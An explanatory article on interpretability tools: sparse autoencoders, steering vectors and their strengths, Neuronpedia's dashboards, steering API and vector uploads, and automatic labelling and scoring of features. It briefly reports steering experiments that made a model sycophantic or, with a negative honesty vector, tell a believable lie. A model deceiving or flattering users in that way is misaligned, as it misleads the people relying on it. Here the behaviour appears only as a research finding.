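# Public tools for browsing model features and sharing steering vectors

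## Features, steering vectors and what researchers share

Language models compute with long lists of numbers that nobody designed by hand. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Besides papers, they now publish searchable catalogues of a model's internal patterns on websites such as Neuronpedia, and they upload the underlying files to Hugging Face and similar sites, which host models and datasets for download. Anyone with a browser can look up a pattern, read a short description of it, and often switch it on to see how the model's writing changes. How much visitors should trust what they find depends on how the patterns and descriptions are produced.

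### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes for a given token at a given layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running activation, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back. A layer is either an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token separately.

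Researchers tried for years to find meaning in individual *neurons*, the hidden units in an MLP layer, with little success. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons, so each neuron takes part in many combinations.

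If that is right, the meaningful units are directions in activation space, and most of them will not correspond to any single neuron. The same researchers found a direction for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that matches it most closely responds to a mix of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part, so someone who inspected only neurons would have missed the Arabic direction.

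### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers find such directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. They train it after the language model is finished, on activations that they collect by running the model over a great deal of text. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as two steps. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and produces a much longer list f:

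f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc yields one number, the bias b_enc shifts it, and the function σ sets it to zero unless it is large enough. Nearly all the entries of f come out as zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few that remain:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here dᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec. The columns together form the *dictionary*. A *feature* is one column dᵢ paired with a value fᵢ, which measures how strongly that column is present.

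Training adjusts the matrices and biases to keep both the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and a penalty on the values in f small. For example, take the activation (3, 0, 4) and a dictionary of four directions of length 1: the three axes and the slanted direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation perfectly as 3 of the first axis plus 4 of the third, or as 5 of the slanted direction. If the penalty is the sum of the values, it is 7 for the first option and 5 for the second, so training favours the slanted direction. Lieberum and colleagues penalise the number of active features instead, which also favours the slanted direction because it uses one feature rather than two.

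Real dictionaries are far larger, and their reconstructions are far less exact. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a dictionary covers a model only in part. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

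A *transcoder* is similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that it uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

Both methods are based on the view that neurons are a poor unit of analysis, which recent results have somewhat weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further and describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". By contrast, Templeton and colleagues had found that, for 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The two results need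 not conflict, since they concern different models and different kinds of dictionary, but finding a feature in a dictionary is no longer a good reason to assume that studying neurons would not have revealed it.

### Adding a direction back in

A decoder column has the same length as the activation it helps to rebuild, so a researcher can add it to the activation while the model writes. A direction used this way is a *steering vector*, and the simplest rule for applying it is

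x' = x + αv

where x is the activation, v the steering vector and α the *strength*. The changed activation x' then goes on through the remaining layers.

Templeton and colleagues call their procedure clamping. They split the activation x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature to a chosen value c, and add the error back unchanged. The result is x' = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's original value and dᵢ is its decoder column. Clamping is therefore the additive rule with dᵢ as v and a strength, c − fᵢ, that varies from token to token. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

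The fact that autoencoder features can steer a model is an experimental finding, because the autoencoder learns only to copy activations and its training includes no information about how a direction affects the model's output. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature could in principle respond reliably to something and have no function. Only an intervention gives evidence of what a feature does, since a list of texts that activate it is evidence of when it activates.

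The other common source of steering vectors needs no dictionary. A researcher writes one set of prompts that show some behaviour and another set that do not, runs both through the model, and subtracts the averages:

v = (mean activation over the positive prompts) − (mean activation over the negative prompts)

The documentation of *Steering Vectors*, a software library for this purpose, gives an example for sycophancy. Both prompts contain the same question from someone who believes in the healing power of crystals, followed by the same two possible replies. The positive prompt ends with answer A, which agrees with the person, and the negative prompt ends with answer B, which does not. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two standard versions of this method. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position. Contrastive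 Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position as the model writes.

Poorly chosen prompts can make the vector capture more than the intended concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and the subtraction keeps those differences too. In the crystals example, the prompts differ in agreement, but one also has the letter A and the other the letter B. A vector made from that pair alone would mix agreement with the choice of letter, so a careful maker would swap the letters in half of the pairs.

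However, the method takes very little compute. The vgel.me blog post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* shows how to build what hobbyists call a control vector in about a minute. It uses principal component analysis to find the main direction of variation in the paired differences, instead of taking their mean, and makes one vector per layer. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), describes a less common third method, which optimises a vector directly until the model's outputs score well.

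Researchers have not settled whether dictionary features or differences of means give better steering vectors. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods on seven concepts, computing each difference of means from one or two examples with the concept and one or two without it. The methods did about equally well on two concepts, and only the feature steered usefully on the other five, which included secrecy and sycophancy. But the researchers had picked those seven because feature steering already worked on them, and they tuned the strengths by hand. They say the simpler method may do as well or better with more examples. They think a dictionary is mainly valuable for finding directions nobody had thought to look for.

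### Why the strength matters

Take the activation x = (3, 0, 4) again. Its length, or norm, is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. Let v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 2.5. Then

x' = (3, 0, 4) + 2.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2.5, 4)

The addition is half as long as the original activation. It brings the norm to about 5.6 and turns the activation by about 27 degrees. The next layer still receives mostly the original content.

With α = 25 the result is (3, 25, 4). The 3 and the 4 are unchanged, but the norm is now about 25.5 and the activation has turned by about 79 degrees, so it points almost entirely along v. What the model had computed about the sentence so far is now only a small part of the activation, and later layers receive an input unlike anything that occurred in training.

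Real models behave much as this arithmetic suggests. Templeton and colleagues got interesting results mostly by setting a feature outside its normal range, typically up to ten times its maximum. A hundred times the maximum usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The range of useful strengths can be narrow. In the vgel.me post, an honesty vector at strength −1.5 made the model tell its boss a believable lie about a work event, but at −2 the model said that the sky was green that day. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning to find a strength that has an effect without doing damage.

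Shrinking the steered activation back to its original norm is only a partial fix. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that the concepts it studied lie mainly in an activation's direction, but that holding the norm strictly fixed after a large change in direction can itself degrade the text.

α has no standard unit, so a published strength is of little use to others without its unit, model and layer. An α of 2.5 is half the norm of the toy activation, but would be half a percent of an activation with norm 500. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that norms vary considerably between layers and between model families, so it states strength as a fraction of the activation's own norm and tests values from 0 to 1. On that scale, the two toy strengths are 0.5 and 5. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of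 a feature's maximum, and the vgel.me code takes a bare coefficient.

### What people share, and how

Researchers pass around five kinds of object, and each needs a different check.

| Object | What it is | How a user can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary weights | The encoder and decoder matrices and biases | Run them on the matching model and measure the reconstruction error |
| Dashboard | A web page for one feature: top activating texts, promoted tokens, labels, a test box | Type in new text and see whether the feature comes on |
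| Label | A short description of a feature, usually by a language model | Try texts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not |
| Attribution graph | A diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt | Change a feature in the graph and see whether the output changes as predicted |
| Steering vector | A direction to add to activations | Compare outputs with and without it, at several strengths |

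Researchers share features and steering vectors through hosted services or as downloads. With a hosted service, the operator runs the model and the user needs only a browser, but can do only what the page allows and only while the operator keeps it running. The interpretability company Goodfire, for example, offered a browser interface for steering Meta's Llama 3, but its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* now opens with a notice from February 2026 that the company has deprecated the interface. The user of a download must supply the hardware and some code, but can run any experiment, and nobody can withdraw the downloaded files. Some releases offer both options. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to a Neuronpedia demonstration and to weights on Hugging Face.

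Sharing matters most for dictionaries, because few people have the compute and storage to make a full set. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders across the layers of the Gemma 2 models. This took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and they saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Activations from a single position in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, over 8 billion tokens, filled about 100 tebibytes. The successor used even more storage, about 110 petabytes according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*. A university group that wants to study features at every layer of such a model will mostly have to use somebody else's dictionaries and accept any flaws in them.

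In 2020 OpenAI launched Microscope, an online collection of images showing what activates the neurons of several vision networks. In 2023 it published a viewer for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, with descriptions written by GPT-4. Later that year Bricken and colleagues released a searchable browser for the features of 90 dictionaries, showing the texts that activate each feature and its effects on the output. Templeton and colleagues published an interactive browser with their paper in May 2024. Two days later, on 23 May, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes it as Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, without added instructions or retraining. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed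 to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The demonstration stayed online for 24 hours. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic could download it and repeat the experiment.

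## Neuronpedia: a public database of model internals

Neuronpedia offers the public something like Golden Gate Claude, but with millions of features to choose from and on models whose weights anyone can download. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in 2023. It lists releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, as well as work by individual researchers. Every feature has a dashboard, and most of the site's other tools lead to a dashboard or start from one.

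### What a dashboard contains

Feature 13468 belongs to a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The dictionary has 16,384 features and covers the residual stream as it leaves layer 3. The feature's Neuronpedia dashboard shows the label "terms related to iconicity and recognition in cultural contexts", which GPT-4o mini wrote at the request of an automated account. As Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains, visitors can vote on labels and add their own. The site can also score a label out of 100, but many labels have no score. Feature 2878 of the layer 20 dictionary has three different labels, none of them scored.

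The top activating texts are the passages in which the feature was strongest. They are also the main evidence given to a language model when it writes a label. They come from a fixed sample, which for this dictionary is 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each (about 4.7 million tokens) from the Pile, a public text collection. The top texts may misrepresent a feature that needs more than 128 tokens of context or responds mainly to something rare in the Pile. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a chat model, the site shows top texts from chats as well as from ordinary documents.

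Activation density is the share of sampled tokens on which a feature is active. Feature 13468 has a density of 0.212%, or about 10,000 tokens. Feature 2878, which one of its labels describes as "numbers and separators", has a density of 2.132%, or about 100,000 tokens. A feature for the word "iceberg" in the larger Gemma 2 27B has a density of only 0.003%. Its sample was about 3.1 million tokens, so everything the dashboard shows about when this feature is active is based on roughly a hundred tokens.

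Two columns list the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. Feature 13468 promotes "iconic" (1.35), "landmark" (1.31), "milestone" (1.17) and "breakthrough" (1.07), and it suppresses programming terms such as "databind" (−0.66). EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for automatic labelling, gives the usual formula for these numbers:

token scores = W_U dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder column and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The calculation needs no text, but it skips all the layers between the feature and the output. The iceberg feature is in layer 10, and its top promoted tokens include a closing HTML tag and the German word for "difficult". Such a list is no reason to reject the label, because later layers may well use the feature in ways that this calculation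 cannot capture.

The dashboard also lists similar features by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. The list helps visitors find near-duplicates and related features in the same dictionary.

The test box runs the model on whatever the visitor types and shows where the feature activates. To test whether feature 13468 responds only to the words "iconic" and "landmark", a visitor can type a sentence about a famous building that uses neither word. The steer button next to the box opens the same feature in the steering tool.

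Visitors can bookmark a feature, comment on it or add it to a list with a description. Each feature has a permanent link, so two people can be sure they are discussing the same direction. The link consists of the model, the dictionary and the feature's number, for example gemma-2-2b/20-gemmascope-res-16k/2878. A small change to the link returns the same data in machine-readable form, and researchers can embed a live dashboard in their own web pages. Nobody had commented on any of the three example features or added them to a list. The site has tens of millions of features, and visitors will probably never look at most of them.

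### Searching by label and by prompt

Visitors can search the feature labels. According to the project's README file, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the site uses an OpenAI model to turn the query into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for labels with similar embeddings, so a search for "cat" also finds labels that mention "feline" or "tabby".

This search looks only at feature descriptions, so it misses a cat feature whose description is wrong or missing. It can also return a feature that has little to do with cats if a language model wrongly described it as a cat feature. If a search for "deception" returns nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

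The other method is to enter a prompt. The site runs the model on it and returns the features that were most active, either over the whole text or token by token. The ranking doesn't use labels, so this search can find features with bad labels. It works only for models the site currently runs.

The search also has limitations. It cannot return features missing from the dictionary. Features that activate on many texts, like feature 2878, can crowd out weaker but more specific ones. A feature that activates strongly on one question about cats may be responding to its grammar, length or question form rather than its topic. Running several prompts that share only the topic helps separate these possibilities, as does testing the candidate features on their dashboards afterwards.

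### Steering in the browser

On the steering page, the visitor chooses a model and one or more features, sets the strength of each feature with a slider, and sends a message. The default model replies on the left and the steered model on the right, so the visitor does not attribute to the feature something the model would have written anyway. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the visitor can also fix the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices while writing, to get the same output again. A share button saves the conversation and creates a link to it.

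A saved conversation is only one example, and the person sharing it may have tried many seeds and steering strengths before choosing it. The link doesn't show those earlier attempts, so it helps to try other seeds and questions before drawing conclusions.

By default, the site uses the additive rule, x' = x + αv, where α is the strength. The documentation describes a negative strength as removing the feature, which is only roughly right. For the activation (3, 0, 4) and the vector (0, 0, 1), a strength of −4 gives (3, 0, 0), which removes the component exactly, but −10 gives (3, 0, −6), which reverses the component's direction. The strength needed to remove a feature exactly differs from token to token, so no single slider setting removes it everywhere.

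The site's orthogonal decomposition method avoids this problem. It splits the activation into a part p along the vector and a remainder at right angles to it, and multiplies only p by the strength:

x' = (x − p) + αp, where p = ((x·v)/(v·v)) v

In the example p is (0, 0, 4). A strength of 0 now gives (3, 0, 0), a strength of 1 changes nothing, and a strength of 2 gives (3, 0, 8). But the method can only amplify, shrink or reverse a component that is already there. If the vector is (0, 1, 0), then p is zero and no strength has any effect, whereas plain addition would introduce the new component. Addition is better for making a model talk about something it was not already representing, and orthogonal decomposition is better for removing a direction. Strengths do not carry over between the two methods, since 1 means "no change" in orthogonal decomposition and "add the vector once" in addition.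 The site also has a third method, which caps how far activations can go along a vector.

### Repeating a result through the API

Programs can use the same tools through an API (application programming interface), which accepts requests over the internet. Neuronpedia's documentation gives a complete steering request for Gemma 2 2B:

| Field | Value | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | "The most iconic structure on Earth is" | The input text |
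| modelId | gemma-2-2b | The model |
| layer | 20-gemmascope-res-16k | The dictionary, and with it the layer |
| index | 3124 | The feature |
| strength | 38.5 | The strength for this feature |
| strength_multiplier | 4 | A factor applied to all strengths |
| steer_method | SIMPLE_ADDITIVE | The steering rule |
| temperature | 0.5 | How much randomness the model uses |
| presence_penalty | 0 | Whether the model avoids tokens it has already written |
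| n_tokens | 48 | The maximum length |
| seed | 16 | The random choices |

The reply contains both the default and the steered text. The request does not include the feature's label, so a reader has to open the dashboard to find out what feature 3124 is supposed to represent.

The effective strength is 38.5 × 4 = 154. Someone who copied the 38.5 without the multiplier would apply a quarter of the intended strength and might conclude that the feature has no effect. If the decoder column has length 1, the request adds a vector of length 154 to each steered activation. Whether that is large depends on the norm of the activations at layer 20, which the request does not include.

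The model, dictionary and index together identify the direction, and the two strength fields and the method determine how the site applies it. Someone with the downloaded weights could reproduce this part of the experiment without Neuronpedia. The seed matters because the temperature is above 0. At 0, the model would always pick the most likely token.

However, no field records which software ran the model, and Neuronpedia has changed that software. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the site had begun using the nnsight library for several models, and seven months later Neuronpedia introduced its own engine. Two engines can round numbers slightly differently, which can change one token and, as a result, all the text after it. A fixed seed should therefore repeat a result exactly only while the software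 stays the same. Checking whether the steered text still shows the same effect over many seeds is a more reliable test.

### Uploading a vector

Users can also steer models with their own vectors. They sign up for a free account, get a key, and send the vector with a few lines of Python. Neuronpedia's example uploads a vector for dinosaurs, specifying the label ("dinosaurs"), the model (the chat version of Gemma 2 2B), the layer (20), the hook, the vector's values and a default strength of 44. When asked for a one-sentence story, the steered model wrote about the last dinosaur roaring under a dying sun.

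The hook specifies where in the layer the vector goes, and it is easy to get wrong. The dinosaur vector uses the residual stream entering layer 20, while the Gemma Scope dictionary in the request above uses the residual stream leaving it. A user who mixed them up would steer one layer away from the intended point. The model would probably still respond, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

The example has no fields for the contrasting prompts, the number of examples, the method used to make the vector, a paper or any test results. The label is whatever the uploader typed. The vector still gets a dashboard like a feature's, and other people can steer with it. They can check what it does that way, but they have to ask its maker how it was computed.

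### From labelling game to research host

According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the site started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI. Lin wanted people to label the neurons and language models to score the labels, and hoped to use the results to train a model that could explain neurons accurately. The project became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

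The players did well, but Lin decided that the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, under the direction of the researcher Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia closed the game and began hosting dictionaries and tools for researchers. It opened its API that March. Language models, which can cover millions of features, took over almost all of the labeling.

On 31 March 2025 Lin released the site's code and data. The public data then came to more than 4 terabytes and included over 50 million explanations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionaries, or adapt the code for other uses. This reduced the risk that Goodfire's users ran into, since private copies would still work if the public site closed.

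In 2026 Neuronpedia expanded beyond dictionaries, adding natural language autoencoders in May, HeadVis in June and the Jacobian lens in July, all from Anthropic.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English. It consists of two models. The verbalizer reads an activation and writes a passage about it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that passage, so the passage can be scored by how closely the result matches the original. On the site, a visitor chats with Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B, selects a token, and reads what the verbalizer wrote about the model's activation there. The visitor can also edit the model's reply, for instance by changing "cat" to "dog", and ask for an explanation of the new word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) warn that these systems can confabulate, or produce incorrect explanations. A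 good reconstruction is evidence that the passage as a whole carries information about the activation, but any single sentence in it could still be false. Lin and Chanin also found that the verbalizer could write passable labels for some dictionary features, though they say they have no idea why this works.

HeadVis visualises attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that determine which earlier tokens to read from. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a counterpart to the visualisations that researchers already use for features and neurons. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) show how a head in a small Qwen model responds to a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". At each part of the name, the head attends to the token that followed that part the last time it appeared, which helps the model continue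 the name correctly. They found this head by sorting all 192 heads in the model by a precomputed score for that kind of copying.

The Jacobian lens lists words that the model seems to have in mind but has not written. In the site's main example, someone asks a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and Neuronpedia shows "spiders" at the top of the lens's list. Visitors can also swap one concept for another and see how the answer changes, although this is easy to overdo in smaller models. *jspace-lenses*, an independent replication, gives the calculation for an activation h at layer l:

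lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

The matrix J_l measures how a small change at layer l affects the final residual stream at the same token and later ones, averaged over many prompts. The unembedding matrix W_U then converts the result into token scores, and softmax converts those into probabilities. The promoted tokens on a dashboard come from a similar calculation that omits J_l and so ignores the layers in between. The lens corrects for those layers on average, which may not fit any particular prompt, and its output is limited to single tokens from the model's vocabulary. It also may not work equally well on all models. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, describes a failed replication on GPT-2. As a check on the code, the post replaced J_l with the identity matrix, which gave exactly the output of the older method without J_l, as expected.

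### Scale, money and admission

In October 2026 the home page listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of data, and offered search over 50 million features and vectors. That last figure is lower than two earlier counts. Lin counted more than 60 million features and similar objects in March 2025, and Chanin and colleagues put Gemma Scope 2 alone at over 64 million in January 2026. The home page number must be out of date or cover only part of the database. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also counts 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models.

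In June 2026 the site ran more than 20 of its listed models for live experiments. For the rest, visitors can only look at stored data. Users can make 240 steering requests an hour. In May 2026 the limit for natural language autoencoders was 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. These limits are enough for exploring, but a study with 100 prompts, five strengths and ten seeds needs 5,000 steering requests, which would take about 21 hours. Researchers who want many dashboards can download whole datasets instead of requesting features one at a time.

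Neuronpedia is free to use. Its supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic. Decode also maintains SAELens, a widely used library for training and loading sparse autoencoders. Anthropic is both a funder and a major supplier of releases. Five of the nine releases featured on the home page in October 2026 came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. This may simply reflect how much Anthropic publishes, but the featured list is a poor guide to which methods independent researchers have found most useful.

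Researchers can add a single vector without approval, but they need approval to add a whole dictionary. According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs*, they fill in a short form and get a reply within 72 hours. In the technical process described in the README, the researcher puts the dictionary on Hugging Face, registers it in SAELens, and runs a program that generates the dashboards, which takes between half an hour and a few hours. Finally, the researcher emails Lin, because outsiders cannot add the files to the public site themselves.

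Lin's small team therefore decides what the site hosts. The README's steps include no minimum reconstruction quality and no test of the labels, and the team says it aims to put new research online right away. Two releases on the home page show "Under Peer Review" in place of the authors' names. A listing is evidence that the files load and that the team thought them worth hosting, but it is not a scientific endorsement. Researchers whom the team turns down can still host a private copy.

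### The engine underneath

All of Neuronpedia's live tools run on interp-engine, software that runs the model and reads or changes its activations at the right point. Lin (2026) announced interp-engine in *Introducing* on 31 August 2026 as a new version of the site's earlier software. Anyone can use it for their own research.

Its main contribution to sharing is a standard set of 34 hook points, which are named places in a model's computation where a program can read or replace an activation. Model families arrange and name their parts differently, so researchers have often needed special code for each. With the standard set, "the residual stream leaving layer 20" refers to the corresponding place in GPT-2 and in Gemma 4, so researchers can compare results more easily and are less likely to apply a vector in the wrong place.

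On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the engine also processes over 40 times as much text per second as Hugging Face's standard Transformers library. It gets its speed from vLLM, a program designed for serving models to many users at once. However, Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* notes that such programs rely on optimisations that make activations harder to collect, so a researcher cannot simply attach a hook and save them.

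Lin's team therefore compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models. They found and helped fix several cases in which another engine gave incorrect outputs. Lin does not name the engines or describe the errors, so researchers cannot tell from the announcement whether their earlier results are affected. Incorrect activations are hard to recognize by looking at them, and someone who steered with a faulty engine would most likely have blamed the feature for poor results. Two engines could share a mistake, so agreement between them does not prove that their outputs are correct, but anyone can run the public comparison scripts on the model they use.

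## Automatic labels: one vector with two explanations

On 19 January 2026 the account "johnny" uploaded a steering vector for Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia's *Assistant Vector for Llama 3.3 70 Instruct* (2026), the vector belongs in the residual stream leaving layer 40 and has a default strength of 10. It comes from research into how a model represents its role as an assistant. In June 2026 its page had two labels, "sentences or tokens that mark instructions, steps, or imperative/advice-style guidance" from GPT-5 mini and "Support and self-care" from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither label had a score. The page showed "No Known Activations" where a dashboard normally lists the top activating texts.

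After someone uploads a vector, other users can generate an explanation for it by choosing a labelling method and a language model and pressing a button. Two users had done this here, so the page shows two explanations. Scoring is a separate step, and nobody had scored either one.

Readers can conclude very little from the two labels. The users chose different methods as well as different models, so either choice could explain the disagreement. The labels may be compatible, because chatbots often give people steps to follow and often offer them support, and each label could describe part of one pattern. Both could also be wrong. The page doesn't record which texts the labelling models were given, and neither label describes the effect of steering with the vector, which is its intended use.

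The activations are probably missing because the examples had not loaded. Both labelling methods start from texts that activate the feature, so the labelling models were presumably given some. The same line has also appeared on a Neuronpedia page for a feature that does activate, with a measured density of 0.319%.

### What the labelling model reads

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind OpenAI's neuron descriptions. Lin adapted it into token-activation labelling, Neuronpedia's older method, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. The labelling model receives activating texts with one token per line, each followed by its activation. For a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't", three lines might be "I 0", "don't 0" and "stop 9".

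The newer method, max-activation-plus-logits, gives the labelling model more clues in less text. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* lists 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token itself, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. The labelling model also gets the tokens that came directly after the peaks, as Lin explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025).

Lin added that list for features that predict the next token rather than respond to the current one. One Gemma 2 2B feature peaks on tokens that come just before the number 8. With the older method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers", whereas the newer method produced "say 8". The feature's promoted tokens didn't help, because they were unrelated to 8. For another feature, the promoted tokens alone were enough to produce the label "cities", which the older method had described as a mix of locations,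 political words and code. Lin expects the newer method to do worse on subtle patterns that run over longer texts, because it is limited to very short answers and often relies on lists of tokens, but had not yet found an example.

Even with a single method, the label can depend on which model writes it. Gemini 2.0 Flash labels feature 1 of a layer 0 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B "con", while GPT-4.1 nano labels it "science/tech". The site shows the same excerpt next to both labels, and its phrase "non-consecutively included" fits either. A visitor could check the labels further by typing "the convict confessed" and then a sentence about a microscope into the test box.

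Labels can also go online without anyone reading them first. One Neuronpedia page shows the labelling model's working notes, which include "famous titles, first word" and several other candidate labels.

### How to score a label

To score a label, a second language model uses it to predict the feature's behaviour. In *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues introduced, this scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

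In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and decides for each one whether the feature is active somewhere in it. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages in which the feature was inactive. The score is the balanced accuracy:

score = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

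A scorer that always answered yes would be right on 50 of the 70 passages, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

For example, consider a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that 30 of the activating passages contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop", and that the scorer applies each label perfectly.

| Label | Non-activating passages | Activating accepted | Non-activating rejected | Score |
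|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Random | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | Random | 30 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 0.80 |
| "stop" (too broad) | Random | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| "stop" (too broad) | Half contain "bus stop" | 50 of 50 | 10 of 20 | 0.75 |

The broad label gets a perfect score against random passages because hardly any of them contain the word "stop". It loses points only when the test includes near misses. EleutherAI points out that simulation has a similar bias, since a scorer that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports a more general version of the problem. It tested scoring measures on correct descriptions that had been deliberately made too narrow or too generic, and most measures failed to penalise at least one of the two changes properly.

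A third method, *fuzzing*, marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. It is stricter than detection about where in the passage the feature activates.

### EleutherAI's pipeline and later evidence

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open pipeline around these scores in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran dictionaries over 10 million tokens of text. To label each feature, they showed 40 passages to Llama 3.1 70B, each 32 tokens long and with the active tokens marked. They estimate that labelling a million features this way would cost $200. Scoring those labels by detection, with 100 test passages per feature and the same cheap model, would cost about $5,900. Checking a label therefore costs roughly thirty times as much as writing it, which probably helps explain why so many labels have no score.

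In early results, the labels were about as good as a human's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were not much better than Llama's. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Later work found the scores much less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of dictionary did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, compared with less than 7% for the dictionary type. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as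 much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable measure overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed, which is hard to reconcile with its good correlation with human ratings. Perhaps fuzzing can separate very good labels from very bad ones but can't rank the many in between.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found another problem with Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores. The program that builds the tests puts more marks on the wrong examples (3.6 on average) than on the right ones (1.9). On 500 GPT-2 features, a rule that used only the number of marks, not the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. That rule requires knowing how many marks the wrong examples carry. A version without this information still beat the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844,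 although the comparison was inconclusive on a small set of Gemma runs.

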